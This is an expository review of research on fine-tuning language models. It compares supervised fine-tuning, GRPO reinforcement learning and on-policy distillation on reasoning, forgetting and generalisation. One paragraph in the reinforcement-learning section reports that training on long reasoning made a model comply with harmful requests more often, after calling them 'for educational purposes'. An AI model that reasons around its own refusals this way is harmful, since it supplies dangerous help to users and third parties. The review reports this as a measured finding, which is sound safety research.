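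To find out why longer training helps, the researchers compared two runs with the same number of updates and examples per update. One run went through about 2,500 examples eight times, and the other went through all 20,480 once. The run that repeated examples scored higher on most tests, including GPQA (60% against 47%) and AIME (62% against 48%). The default run, with eight passes over all 20,480 examples, did better still. The researchers attribute this to its more varied data, but it also processed eight times as many examples as either of the other runs.

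Scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics, and responses grew longer again when training ran for 16 epochs at a high, constant learning rate. With the usual declining rate, 16 epochs did little harm.

### The same questions with different solutions

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on other demonstrations, keeping the training schedule the same.

| Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
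|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning and final solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same final solutions, without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions from NuminaMath | 14.0% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about the number game Countdown | 41.7% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

NuminaMath's solutions to the same problems are short and often skip steps. Training on them nearly halved the programming score, while training on the verified traces raised it by 18 points. Because those two datasets differ in length as well as quality, a fairer comparison is between NuminaMath and the final solutions alone, which also contain no long reasoning. The gap in programming between those two is 20 points. However, people wrote the NuminaMath solutions, while a model from the same family as the base model wrote the final solutions, so NuminaMath's may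 have been less familiar to the model as well as less complete.

Countdown requires only basic arithmetic, yet training on its traces improved programming and nearly tripled the AIME score. The traces contain a lot of trial and error, checking and backtracking, so the model probably learned these habits rather than new mathematics. Training on the same traces raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 78% to 92% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but raised InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, only from 54% to 55%.

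Small models also gained much less from the verified traces. After eight epochs, Qwen3-1.7B had dropped from 59% to 56% on MATH-500 and from 9% to 7% on LiveCodeBench. Its programming answers still averaged 29,000 tokens, and in one example it repeats the same check dozens of times without reaching a conclusion. But it improved from 22% to 34% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, so the researchers overstate the problem when they describe its gains as marginal or negative on every test.

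### Reinforcement learning on the same problems, and safety

In a small reinforcement-learning arm of the study, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems, matching the batch size, response limit and number of updates, but not the total computation. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including LiveCodeBench (55% against 44%) and AIME (66% against 20%). Results on instruction following and truthfulness were mixed.

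This reinforcement-learning run was weak. Huan and colleagues reached 56% on AIME with GRPO from the same base model, using more problems. The SFT model also had the advantage of learning from a much larger teacher. The researchers who ran the comparison say that it does not establish a general advantage for SFT and that GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

SFT on long reasoning also made the models less safe. On 300 harmful requests, Qwen3-14B-Base gave a fully harmful answer 20% of the time before training and 54% afterwards, although the training data contained only mathematics. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning raised the figure only to 23%. After training on long reasoning, the model often acknowledged a danger, described the request as "for educational purposes", and then complied. The researchers suggest that it had learned to keep trying ways around obstacles, including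 its own tendency to refuse. They give no safety results for the GRPO models, so the experiment cannot show whether reinforcement learning on the same problems would have avoided this.

### Giving SFT as many traces as reinforcement learning

An SFT dataset often has one solution per problem, whereas reinforcement learning samples several. In a typical run by Hou and colleagues, the model attempted each problem eight times and learned from both its failures and its successes. They asked how much of reinforcement learning's advantage would remain if SFT had as many traces per problem.

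Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. These tests covered science, planning, common sense and several languages. SFT of Qwen2.5-7B used mathematics traces from two sources: the model trained by reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-14B, a stronger model.

| SFT data | Traces | From the RL-trained model | From Qwen3-14B | Best mixture |
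|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct trace per problem | About 15,000 | 38.7 | 34.9 | 40.1 (70% RL-trained) |
| As many traces as in reinforcement learning | 138,264 | 43.7 | 36.7 | 44.4 (90% RL-trained) |

They also tried two intermediate dataset sizes. Dropping the problems that the model had never solved during reinforcement learning left about 10,000 traces and improved the average. Training on 39,623 correct traces, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, brought SFT close to the reinforcement-learning score.

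The evidence supports a tie, because the best mixture's lead of 0.6 points is no larger than the uncertainty. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which does not include variation between training runs, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, an equal mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5.

It is less certain what the tests measure. Three of the 12 account for about four-fifths of the gain from reinforcement learning. On one of these, MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9%, about what guessing would score with ten options. Several SFT models scored between 1% and 4% on it, which again suggests unreadable answers. Without MMLU-Pro and its extended version, MMLU-Pro+, the 70% mixture with one trace per problem averages 44.5 and reinforcement learning averages 44.7. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect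 whether a model states its answer in the expected form, which matters to users but isn't reasoning.

In the largest datasets, 71% of the traces ended in a wrong answer, and SFT trained the model to reproduce them like any others. Hou and colleagues had two other models grade a sample of these traces. One rated the intermediate steps entirely or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 wrong traces with new correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4.

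With computation held roughly constant, Hou and colleagues found that one epoch on all the traces did better than three epochs on the correct traces alone or repeated passes over random subsets. The earlier result seems to be the opposite, since eight passes over a small dataset beat one pass over a large one. However, the extra data there were new problems, while here they were more solutions to the same problems. The long Qwen3-32B traces were probably also less like the base model's own writing, so they may have needed more repetition, though neither study tested this explanation.

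### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they include more of the uncommon ways of solving problems. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each trace, which produced a list of 138, including the pigeonhole principle, proof by contradiction and dynamic programming. A few methods were very common and most were rare. With one trace per problem from the RL-trained model, 101 methods appeared at least 100 times. With eight traces per problem, 132 did. This variety in method is different from the variation in reward that makes an expert harder to copy.

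The researchers then trained a model on traces that used only the common methods. A model trained on unrestricted traces used rare methods 21% more often than this one on MMLU-Pro and 37% more often on MMLU-Pro+. It also used them in more correct answers on MMLU-Pro, 108 against 40. Hou and colleagues conclude that covering rare methods causes better generalisation. The experiment does show that a model uses rare methods more when it was trained on them. The count of correct answers is weaker evidence, because it would also rise if the model trained on unrestricted traces were better at the test or at formatting its answers.

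A theorem makes the argument precise for a simple transformer with one attention layer, trained for a single step. Each question has K solution methods, each with its own cue, and the model already knows which answer goes with which cue. Training prompts contain a mixture of cues, so any method works, but a test prompt contains only one cue, so only the matching method works. The demonstrations use one method often and the others rarely.

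Both kinds of training solve the training questions. On the test prompts, reinforcement learning's error is at most of order 1/K³ whichever cue appears. SFT does equally well on methods that make up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations for a question, but gives the correct answer at most half the time for methods with a share below 1/K. The theorem doesn't cover shares between these thresholds. With K = 100 methods, the thresholds are about 22% and 1%, so at most four methods can reach the higher one.

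The theorem therefore concerns how evenly the demonstrations cover the methods, not how many there are. A larger sample from the same source contains more examples of a rare method, but that method's average share stays the same. The result for reinforcement learning also depends on the simplified model starting with equal probability on every method. Rewarding all correct answers equally then keeps those probabilities equal. A real base model already gives some methods much higher probability than others, and reinforcement learning often narrows its range of answers further.

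### Copying a model that has already learned from rewards

The main objection to Hou and colleagues' result is that a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote their best demonstrations. That model had already trained on the same problems, from the same starting point, with rewards for correct answers. To reproduce the result, a developer would have to complete the reinforcement learning first, and would then already have a model about as good.

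The SFT data also depended on a verifier, which removed every trace with a wrong answer from the smaller datasets. In the largest datasets, it determined how many correct and incorrect traces each problem received, so that the numbers matched those from reinforcement learning.

When all 138,264 traces came from Qwen3-14B instead, SFT averaged 36.7, less than a third of the way from the base model's score to the reinforcement-learning (RL) score, so a large number of traces was not enough without the right source. With traces from the RL-trained model, SFT scored 43.7, against 43.8 for the RL-trained model itself, as imitation theory would predict for a learner with plenty of demonstrations from an expert it can represent.

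The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training loss does not by itself cause memorisation, because SFT transferred what another model had learned through reinforcement learning, as it did in the card game. But the experiment does not show that a developer can get the same improvement without rewards. The same applies to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, which found similar results after replacing Qwen3-32B's traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning came from reinforcement learning. NuminaMath's demonstrations were the only human-written ones in either study, and they were the least useful.

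### Demonstrations that fit the base model

The RL-trained model's traces may also have worked well because they were close to what the base model would have written. Hou and colleagues favour this explanation, and their mathematics results are consistent with it. With one trace per problem, training on either source brought the model to about 14% on AIME, but training on Qwen3-14B's solutions hurt its performance on the other tests more. However, the RL-trained model was also better than the base model at those other tests, so training on its traces could have improved the base model there whether or not the traces resembled the base model's own writing.

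Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, tested familiarity more directly, without any reinforcement learning of their own. They collected about ten extra responses to each of some 80,000 mathematics, programming and logic questions, from several large models, and kept those with valid answers. Their method, GRAPE, has the base model calculate the probability of each response and selects the most probable ones for SFT. This table gives average scores on mathematics and programming tests:

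| Base model | Responses from the strongest model | Three times as many random responses | Responses that fit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

For all four base models, responses from the strongest model, Llama-3.1-405B, were less useful than a selection from various models. The method also worked on existing datasets for general instruction following. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 after training on 350,000 selected responses and 33.2 after training on all 1.58 million available. However, longer responses tend to be less probable, so selecting by probability may also favour short ones.

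Training data that fits the base model more closely is not always better. When Zhang, Dai and Peng trained base models on responses from a fine-tuned copy of the same model, the results were worse than with the original dataset, by 7.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute this to a loss of diversity. The mixtures used by Hou and colleagues only weakly support that explanation. In each of their three comparisons, the best mixture beat the RL-trained model's traces alone by 0.5 to 1.4 points, but the other mixtures did no better than those traces, and most did worse. The best share of outside traces was 30% with one trace per problem, 10% with the full budget and 50% for the other base model, so a developer would probably have to find it by trial and error.

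## Forgetting and distillation: what on-policy data does by itself

Demonstrations may work better when they resemble what the base model would have written. Reinforcement learning takes this further by training the model on its own text throughout, but it also uses rewards. To separate the effect of the text from that of the rewards, researchers have kept the model's own text and simplified the training signal to either a filter for correct answers or a teacher model's probabilities for each token.

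### Losing old skills

Fine-tuning can improve a model at one task and make it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming, and measured the robot model's forgetting on opening and closing drawers. SFT used correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. Reinforcement learning used a reward of one for success and zero for failure, with no KL penalty.

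Forgetting depends on the training settings, so dozens of language models were trained with each method, reinforcement learning and SFT, to compare the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As accuracy on the new task rose, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old performance, while the SFT models lost more and more of it. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on other tasks. In chemistry, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off under SFT.

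Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with larger models. They generated SFT demonstrations with Llama-3.3-70B and removed wrong answers using the same check that supplied the reward for GRPO. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
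|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Some scores fell so far after SFT that the models may have stopped answering in a usable form. On AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary requests, Llama's win rate fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty is not the main reason GRPO causes less forgetting.

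### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. To run enough experiments, they built a small task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that skill it lost.

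The KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned networks, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. Measures of change in the network's weights explained at most 58%, and measures of change in its activations at most 55%. For the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation.

The digit task shows how two perfect policies can be at different distances from the base model. Suppose the base network gives each even digit a probability of 16% for this picture and each odd digit 4%. A perfect policy has to drop the odd digits. If it keeps the even ones in proportion, each gets 20%, and the KL divergence of the new policy from the base is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If the SFT labels for even digits are always 0, the resulting policy is also perfect, but its divergence is log(1/0.16), or 1.83.

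Reinforcement learning tends towards the nearer policy because it starts from the model's own answers. With a reward of one or zero, each update moves the policy towards its current distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled, which is the closest distribution of correct answers in KL. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that repeating this step leads to the perfect policy closest to the base model, provided the available policies form a suitably simple family, which neural networks generally do not. The theorem also uses KL averaged over the new policy's answers, whereas the best predictor of forgetting is KL averaged over the base model's answers. Both measures predicted forgetting well on the digit task.

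If distance determines forgetting, SFT should forget as little as reinforcement learning when its targets are close enough. To test this, the researchers calculated the closest perfectly accurate distribution for each picture and drew SFT labels from it. This SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. So the SFT loss does not have to cause heavy forgetting.

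They also compared four methods on the chemistry questions. SimPO, a relative of DPO that contrasts correct answers with another model's incorrect ones, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Sampling answers from the current model and training only on the correct ones, which amounts to SFT on fresh, filtered samples, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Lowering the probability of wrong answers can speed up learning, as the preference experiments showed, but it does not seem to be what protects old skills.

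### When the model's own samples go stale

Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on the base model's own correct answers, sampled once before training. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks. It lost 28.9 points when trained instead with SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, and 0.3 points when trained with GRPO.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument about distance, since filtering the base model's answers should produce the closest correct distribution. But the trained model did not stay near that distribution, and its KL divergence from the base model was 39, compared with 4 for GRPO. A plausible reason is that SFT on a stored sample keeps raising the probability of the same few answers to each prompt, even after the model produces them often. Fresh samples change as the model changes. When Chen and colleagues sampled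 new correct answers at the start of each epoch, SFT forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy on the new task was at least comparable to that of SFT on outside answers.

Distance from the base model also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. On MMLU, both models forgot more after SFT on their own stored answers than after SFT on the larger model's answers, even though they moved less from the base model. Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In the bell-curve simulation, reverse KL did so once the new task was far enough from the model's spare curve.

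Other measurements also show that reinforcement learning can change a model very little. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after training, at each position in the trained model's answers. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for a model trained with GRPO, and at more than 83% for one trained with DAPO, a variant that permits larger updates. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions. The base model was already nearly certain of the next token at most of the unchanged positions, which explains part of the stability under reinforcement learning.

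The team generated answers to AIME 2024 problems with the base model, but used the GRPO-trained model's token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing only about 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 8% to more than 25%, matching the trained model. At these positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning mostly selects from what the base model already does, but they do not separate the effects of rewards and on-policy text.

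### A teacher instead of a reward

Distillation makes that separation easier. A student model learns from a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student can copy the tokens the teacher wrote, as in ordinary SFT, or match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Researchers call these targets hard and soft labels. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues proposed an on-policy version for language models, in which the student writes the text:

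1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that response and calculates its own next-token probabilities at each position.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

The procedure needs no reward or correctness check. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write the loss for a response of L tokens as

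(1/L) · Σₜ D( student's probabilities at step t, teacher's probabilities at step t )

where both models see the prompt and the student's text so far, and D is the KL divergence in either direction. Each update treats the sampled text as fixed. Off-policy distillation has the same loss but uses text that the teacher wrote.

Suppose the question is 7 × 8 and the student has written "It is". The table shows how its next-token probabilities change after one step of size one on the raw scores.

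| Next token | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a forward-KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 60% | 2% | 21% | 34% |
| 56 | 30% | 90% | 68% | 56% |
| about | 10% | 8% | 11% | 10% |

If the student wrote "54", the next comparison is between the two models' continuations of "It is 54". A good teacher may give some probability to a correction there, so the student gets training on how to recover, as in DAgger.

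### Teaching itself from a demonstration

A developer who has demonstrations but no stronger model can use the same model as both teacher and student. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) call this self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They put a demonstration in the teacher's prompt and instruct it to give its own response. The student, which doesn't see the demonstration, writes an answer, and the update moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

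For a demonstration c, the method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

An answer has a high reward if seeing the demonstration makes the model more likely to write that answer. SDFT therefore still has a reward in the mathematical sense, but the reward comes entirely from the demonstration and the model's ability to use it.

On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right call 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The demonstration contains the answer, so the 100% doesn't by itself show that the model reasoned well. But the researchers also read 50 reasoning traces from the teacher (the model given a demonstration) and found all of them valid. The teacher stayed fairly close to the base model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary SFT.

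The next table compares SDFT and SFT results, given as percentages. The new facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not seen. The medical test used Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, with demonstrations that contained no written reasoning.

| Test | Before training | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, direct questions | 0 | 80 | 89 |
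| New facts, indirect questions | 0 | 80 | 98 |
| Medical questions | 31.2 | 23.5 | 43.7 |

In the medical test, the SFT model learned from short answers to reason less, and its average response fell from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. With SDFT, the average fell only to 4,180. In a separate experiment, a model trained with SDFT on three tasks in turn kept its earlier skills, while the model trained with SFT lost each skill when training moved to the next task. A repair method from the company Thinking Machines Lab follows SFT with on-policy distillation from the base model on general prompts, but it recovered only part of what SFT had lost.

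SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It should need less computation per prompt than GRPO, since it generates one response instead of a group, but Shenfeld and colleagues give no accuracy scores for reinforcement learning. The method also depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and seven with 14 billion. SDFT also keeps the model close to the base model, which is a disadvantage when the developer wants a large change. For example, it had trouble turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning.

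To test whether training on the student's own text mattered, the researchers also trained students on stored answers from the same teacher, using either hard or soft labels. Both versions beat ordinary SFT on the tool-use task, but neither matched SDFT. This is good evidence for on-policy data, but it comes from only one task. The teacher could also see a demonstration that the student could not, and this mismatch tends to make copying the teacher less effective. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical study, finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT when a model learns a single task.

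### Off-policy distillation with better tuning

In an ordinary distillation setting, Piskorz and colleagues found much less benefit from on-policy data. They distilled Llama and Qwen teachers with 7 or 8 billion parameters into students with 1 to 1.5 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Researchers often associate on-policy distillation with reverse KL and off-policy distillation with forward KL, as *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does in its theory. Piskorz and colleagues tested all four combinations of data source and KL direction, each at two learning rates.

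In the main Llama experiments, the best on-policy setting averaged 72% accuracy and the best off-policy setting 73%. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% with either kind of text, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. Average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher rate, with little difference between on-policy and off-policy text.

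The update formulas for the two directions of KL help explain this. The forward-KL gradient on a token's score is never larger than one. The reverse-KL gradient is weak for tokens the student rarely produces, but it can become very large when the student assigns high probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher. That makes reverse KL more sensitive to which text the student trains on.

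Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate in their SFT experiments, but it reduced the gain on the new task along with the forgetting. Soft labels may explain part of the difference. The teachers in the distillation study also came from the same model families as their students, whereas the SFT models in *RL's Razor* trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, reached a similar conclusion on a task that several AI companies now face. In this task, a developer trains separate experts from one base model with reinforcement learning, then combines their skills in a single student. Xie and colleagues tuned each distillation method separately on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. With Qwen3-8B, every method recovered between 96.9% and 99.3% of the experts'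 gains. On-policy distillation used 383 GPU-hours in one setting and 416 in the other, compared with 26 and 18 for SFT. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the experts' traces, which a developer can reuse across SFT runs.

Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons. They tuned the learning rates and, for SFT, kept only the teacher's successful traces.

| Task | SFT, published | On-policy, published | SFT, repeated | On-policy, repeated |
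|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and instructions | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| School mathematics | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| Household tasks in a text world | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| Competition mathematics with tools | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

All four gaps shrank, although on-policy distillation stayed slightly ahead. The largest change, in the household tasks, came mostly from rebuilding the SFT baseline. The researchers trained it on every action in an episode instead of only the last, and it scored 65.7 even before tuning. In three of the four comparisons, they tuned on the same benchmarks they reported results on, so the repeated scores may be somewhat optimistic.

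Their main experiments point to two reasons why weak baselines are common. Changing only the learning rate moved SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points, and the best rates for off-policy methods were about five times as high as for on-policy ones, so using the same rate for both would put one side at a disadvantage. Removing the teacher's failed traces improved SFT's recovery of the experts' gains by 6.5 to 7 points, but on-policy distillation's by at most 1.6. Part of well-tuned SFT's success therefore comes from a correctness check that on-policy distillation hardly needs.

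Soft labels can also cause errors to accumulate, according to *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026). Where only one token is correct, such as a plus sign in a derivation, a student that matches soft labels imperfectly may leave some probability on the minus sign. Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on the token the teacher chose. Where several tokens are acceptable, such as "excellent" and "great", soft labels preserve useful variety. Wang and colleagues found that mixing hard and soft labels made a student imitate the teacher less closely on the teacher's text, but this loss was smaller than the reduction in extra error on the student's own text. When they distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 3-billion-parameter one, mixed labels beat on-policy distillation by an average of 1.43% with about a tenth of the training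 resources. Combining mixed labels with on-policy text also worked well.

### Harder problems and distant teachers

On-policy text did help when Piskorz and colleagues tested their students on a harder version of the arithmetic game, with four numbers instead of the three used in training. At the lower learning rate, students trained on their own text scored 10 to 15 percentage points higher than off-policy students under both directions of KL. But the lead did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which some off-policy students started near zero and finished with the highest scores. On longer mathematics problems, on-policy distillation with reverse KL also did best at the lower learning rate, though each setting was run only once.

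Training on the student's own text can also keep it from picking up the teacher's unwanted habits. When the teacher was instructed to reason in Spanish, students trained by on-policy distillation with reverse KL mostly continued to answer in English, while those trained with any other combination of data and loss switched almost completely to Spanish. This is probably because even a teacher with these instructions tends to continue an English sentence in English, so the student never had to switch.

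With larger teachers, there is a trade-off between learning new tasks and retaining existing abilities. Xie and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter student experts with 8 billion parameters instead of experts its own size. Across three interactive tasks, SFT recovered 99.3% of the experts' gains but lost 14.8 points on other tests. On-policy distillation lost only 3.3 points but recovered 73.3% of the gains. Part of its better retention may come from the student learning less.

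A teacher may also give poor guidance on text it would not have written. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, compared the usual method, which samples fresh responses from the student during training, with a version that uses responses stored from the student before training. The stored responses worked better for 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs and made training up to 11.4 times as fast. Fresh samples helped only when the student and teacher already favoured much the same tokens. For poorly matched pairs, the student's text could become less like what the teacher would write as it grew longer, which weakened the training signal.

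On-policy data can therefore reduce forgetting and improve performance on harder problems without an external reward, but neither benefit is guaranteed, and careful off-policy training often does as well with much less computation. On-policy data also doesn't reveal when the teacher is wrong. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, no distillation method exceeded the gains of experts based on the same model. A single model trained with rewards on all the tasks at once did so in five of eight settings, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

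## When demonstrations win: rare successes and repeated errors

Training on rewards can make a model better than its teacher, but only if the model's own answers earn different rewards. When almost every attempt fails, or every attempt contains the same mistake, comparing them shows little about what to change. A demonstration supplies the missing answer, and in some experiments this improves results greatly.

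### Diagnosing failed training jobs

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much reinforcement learning adds once a model has learned from good demonstrations. They generated 1,877 tasks, each with the settings and logs of a faulty job for training an AI model on graphics processors (GPUs). The model being tested must name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. For example, if eight GPUs each process 4 examples at a time and the job adds up 16 rounds before each update, the true batch size is 512, even if the settings file lists a different number. A program calculates the right values and gives partial credit, so scores range from 0 to 1.

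The base model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the demonstrations were 1,200 gold answers from the task generator. In a pilot, one pass through them raised the average score on hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO raised it only to 0.314. Sagtani and Garg had planned to ask which method learns better. After the pilot, but before the full run, they changed the question in writing to what reinforcement learning adds after SFT. They also held out 241 tasks with new wordings and new fault variants, and tested no model on them before the full run.

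The full run used two passes of SFT and 60 steps of GRPO:

| Training | Hard tasks | Ordinary test tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.338 | 0.340 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.858 |
| GRPO alone | 0.325 | 0.361 | 0.370 |

The two main tests covered tasks that involve calculation or several interacting faults. On the shifted set, GRPO after SFT added 0.33 points on a scale of 0 to 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.68. On the hard set it added 0.22 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.51. Sagtani and Garg call the first result "modest but measurable", which is slightly generous. They trained each model only once, so the intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between training runs. Correcting for the two tests would probably bring the lower end of the first interval below zero.

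SFT did equally well on the ordinary and shifted tasks, so the shift seems to have been very easy. The faults and the rules for calculating the answers stayed the same, unlike in the card game, where the value of a king changed. The result is strong evidence that SFT can learn a narrow skill efficiently, but weak evidence about how it copes with a serious change.

Sagtani and Garg list other limits, including that they used only one small model and one reinforcement-learning algorithm. The demonstrations were perfect, because the program that set the tasks also wrote the answers. The program was also deterministic, and deterministic experts are the easiest to copy in Foster, Block and Misra's theory. The reinforcement learning was very short. With 16 prompts per step and eight answers to each, the model learned from 7,680 answers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by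 reinforcement learning alone, learned from about 5.3 million, based on figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### Why equal scores give no signal

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt by converting each reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If one answer earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful answer has an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the others has about −0.38.

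A rare success has a strong effect when it occurs, but it may take a long time to occur. If the success rate is p, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate on the prompt | Groups that contain both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

If every prompt in Sagtani and Garg's run had a success rate of 0.1%, only about eight of the 960 groups would have contained a success.

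Developers can avoid some of the waste by sampling prompts until every group in the batch has a mix of right and wrong answers, as described in *DAPO* (2025). Adding this step to several other improvements raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%. But the filter discards problems that the model never solves, so it doesn't help the model learn them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of such problems and a model's performance during training. Weaker models have more unsolved problems, so the correlation doesn't show that the missing signal held them back.

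Even with unlimited samples, training on rewards promotes rare answers slowly, as Tajwar and colleagues showed for reverse KL. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, compare reward training with likelihood training in a simplified setting that follows a single training example. There, the probability p of the right answer grows at a rate proportional to p² when training maximises expected reward, and to p when it maximises the likelihood of that answer.

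With both constants set to one, raising p from 0.1% to 50% takes 998 units of time under the first rule and 6.2 under the second. Raising it from one in a million to 50% takes about a million units under the first rule and about 13 under the second. GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets some of this difference, but only in groups that contain a success.

Lin and Ie tested the prediction by removing the instructions from the prompts of three question-answering benchmarks. Their Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models then almost never produced the right answer in the required form, and GRPO scored zero on all three. They also tried a method in which the model samples its own reasoning and is trained to make the known answer more likely after that reasoning. This method brought the smallest model to 22% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. With instructions in the prompt, GRPO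 reached 18%, or 30% with a more lenient reward, so a better prompt can sometimes get reinforcement learning started without demonstrations.

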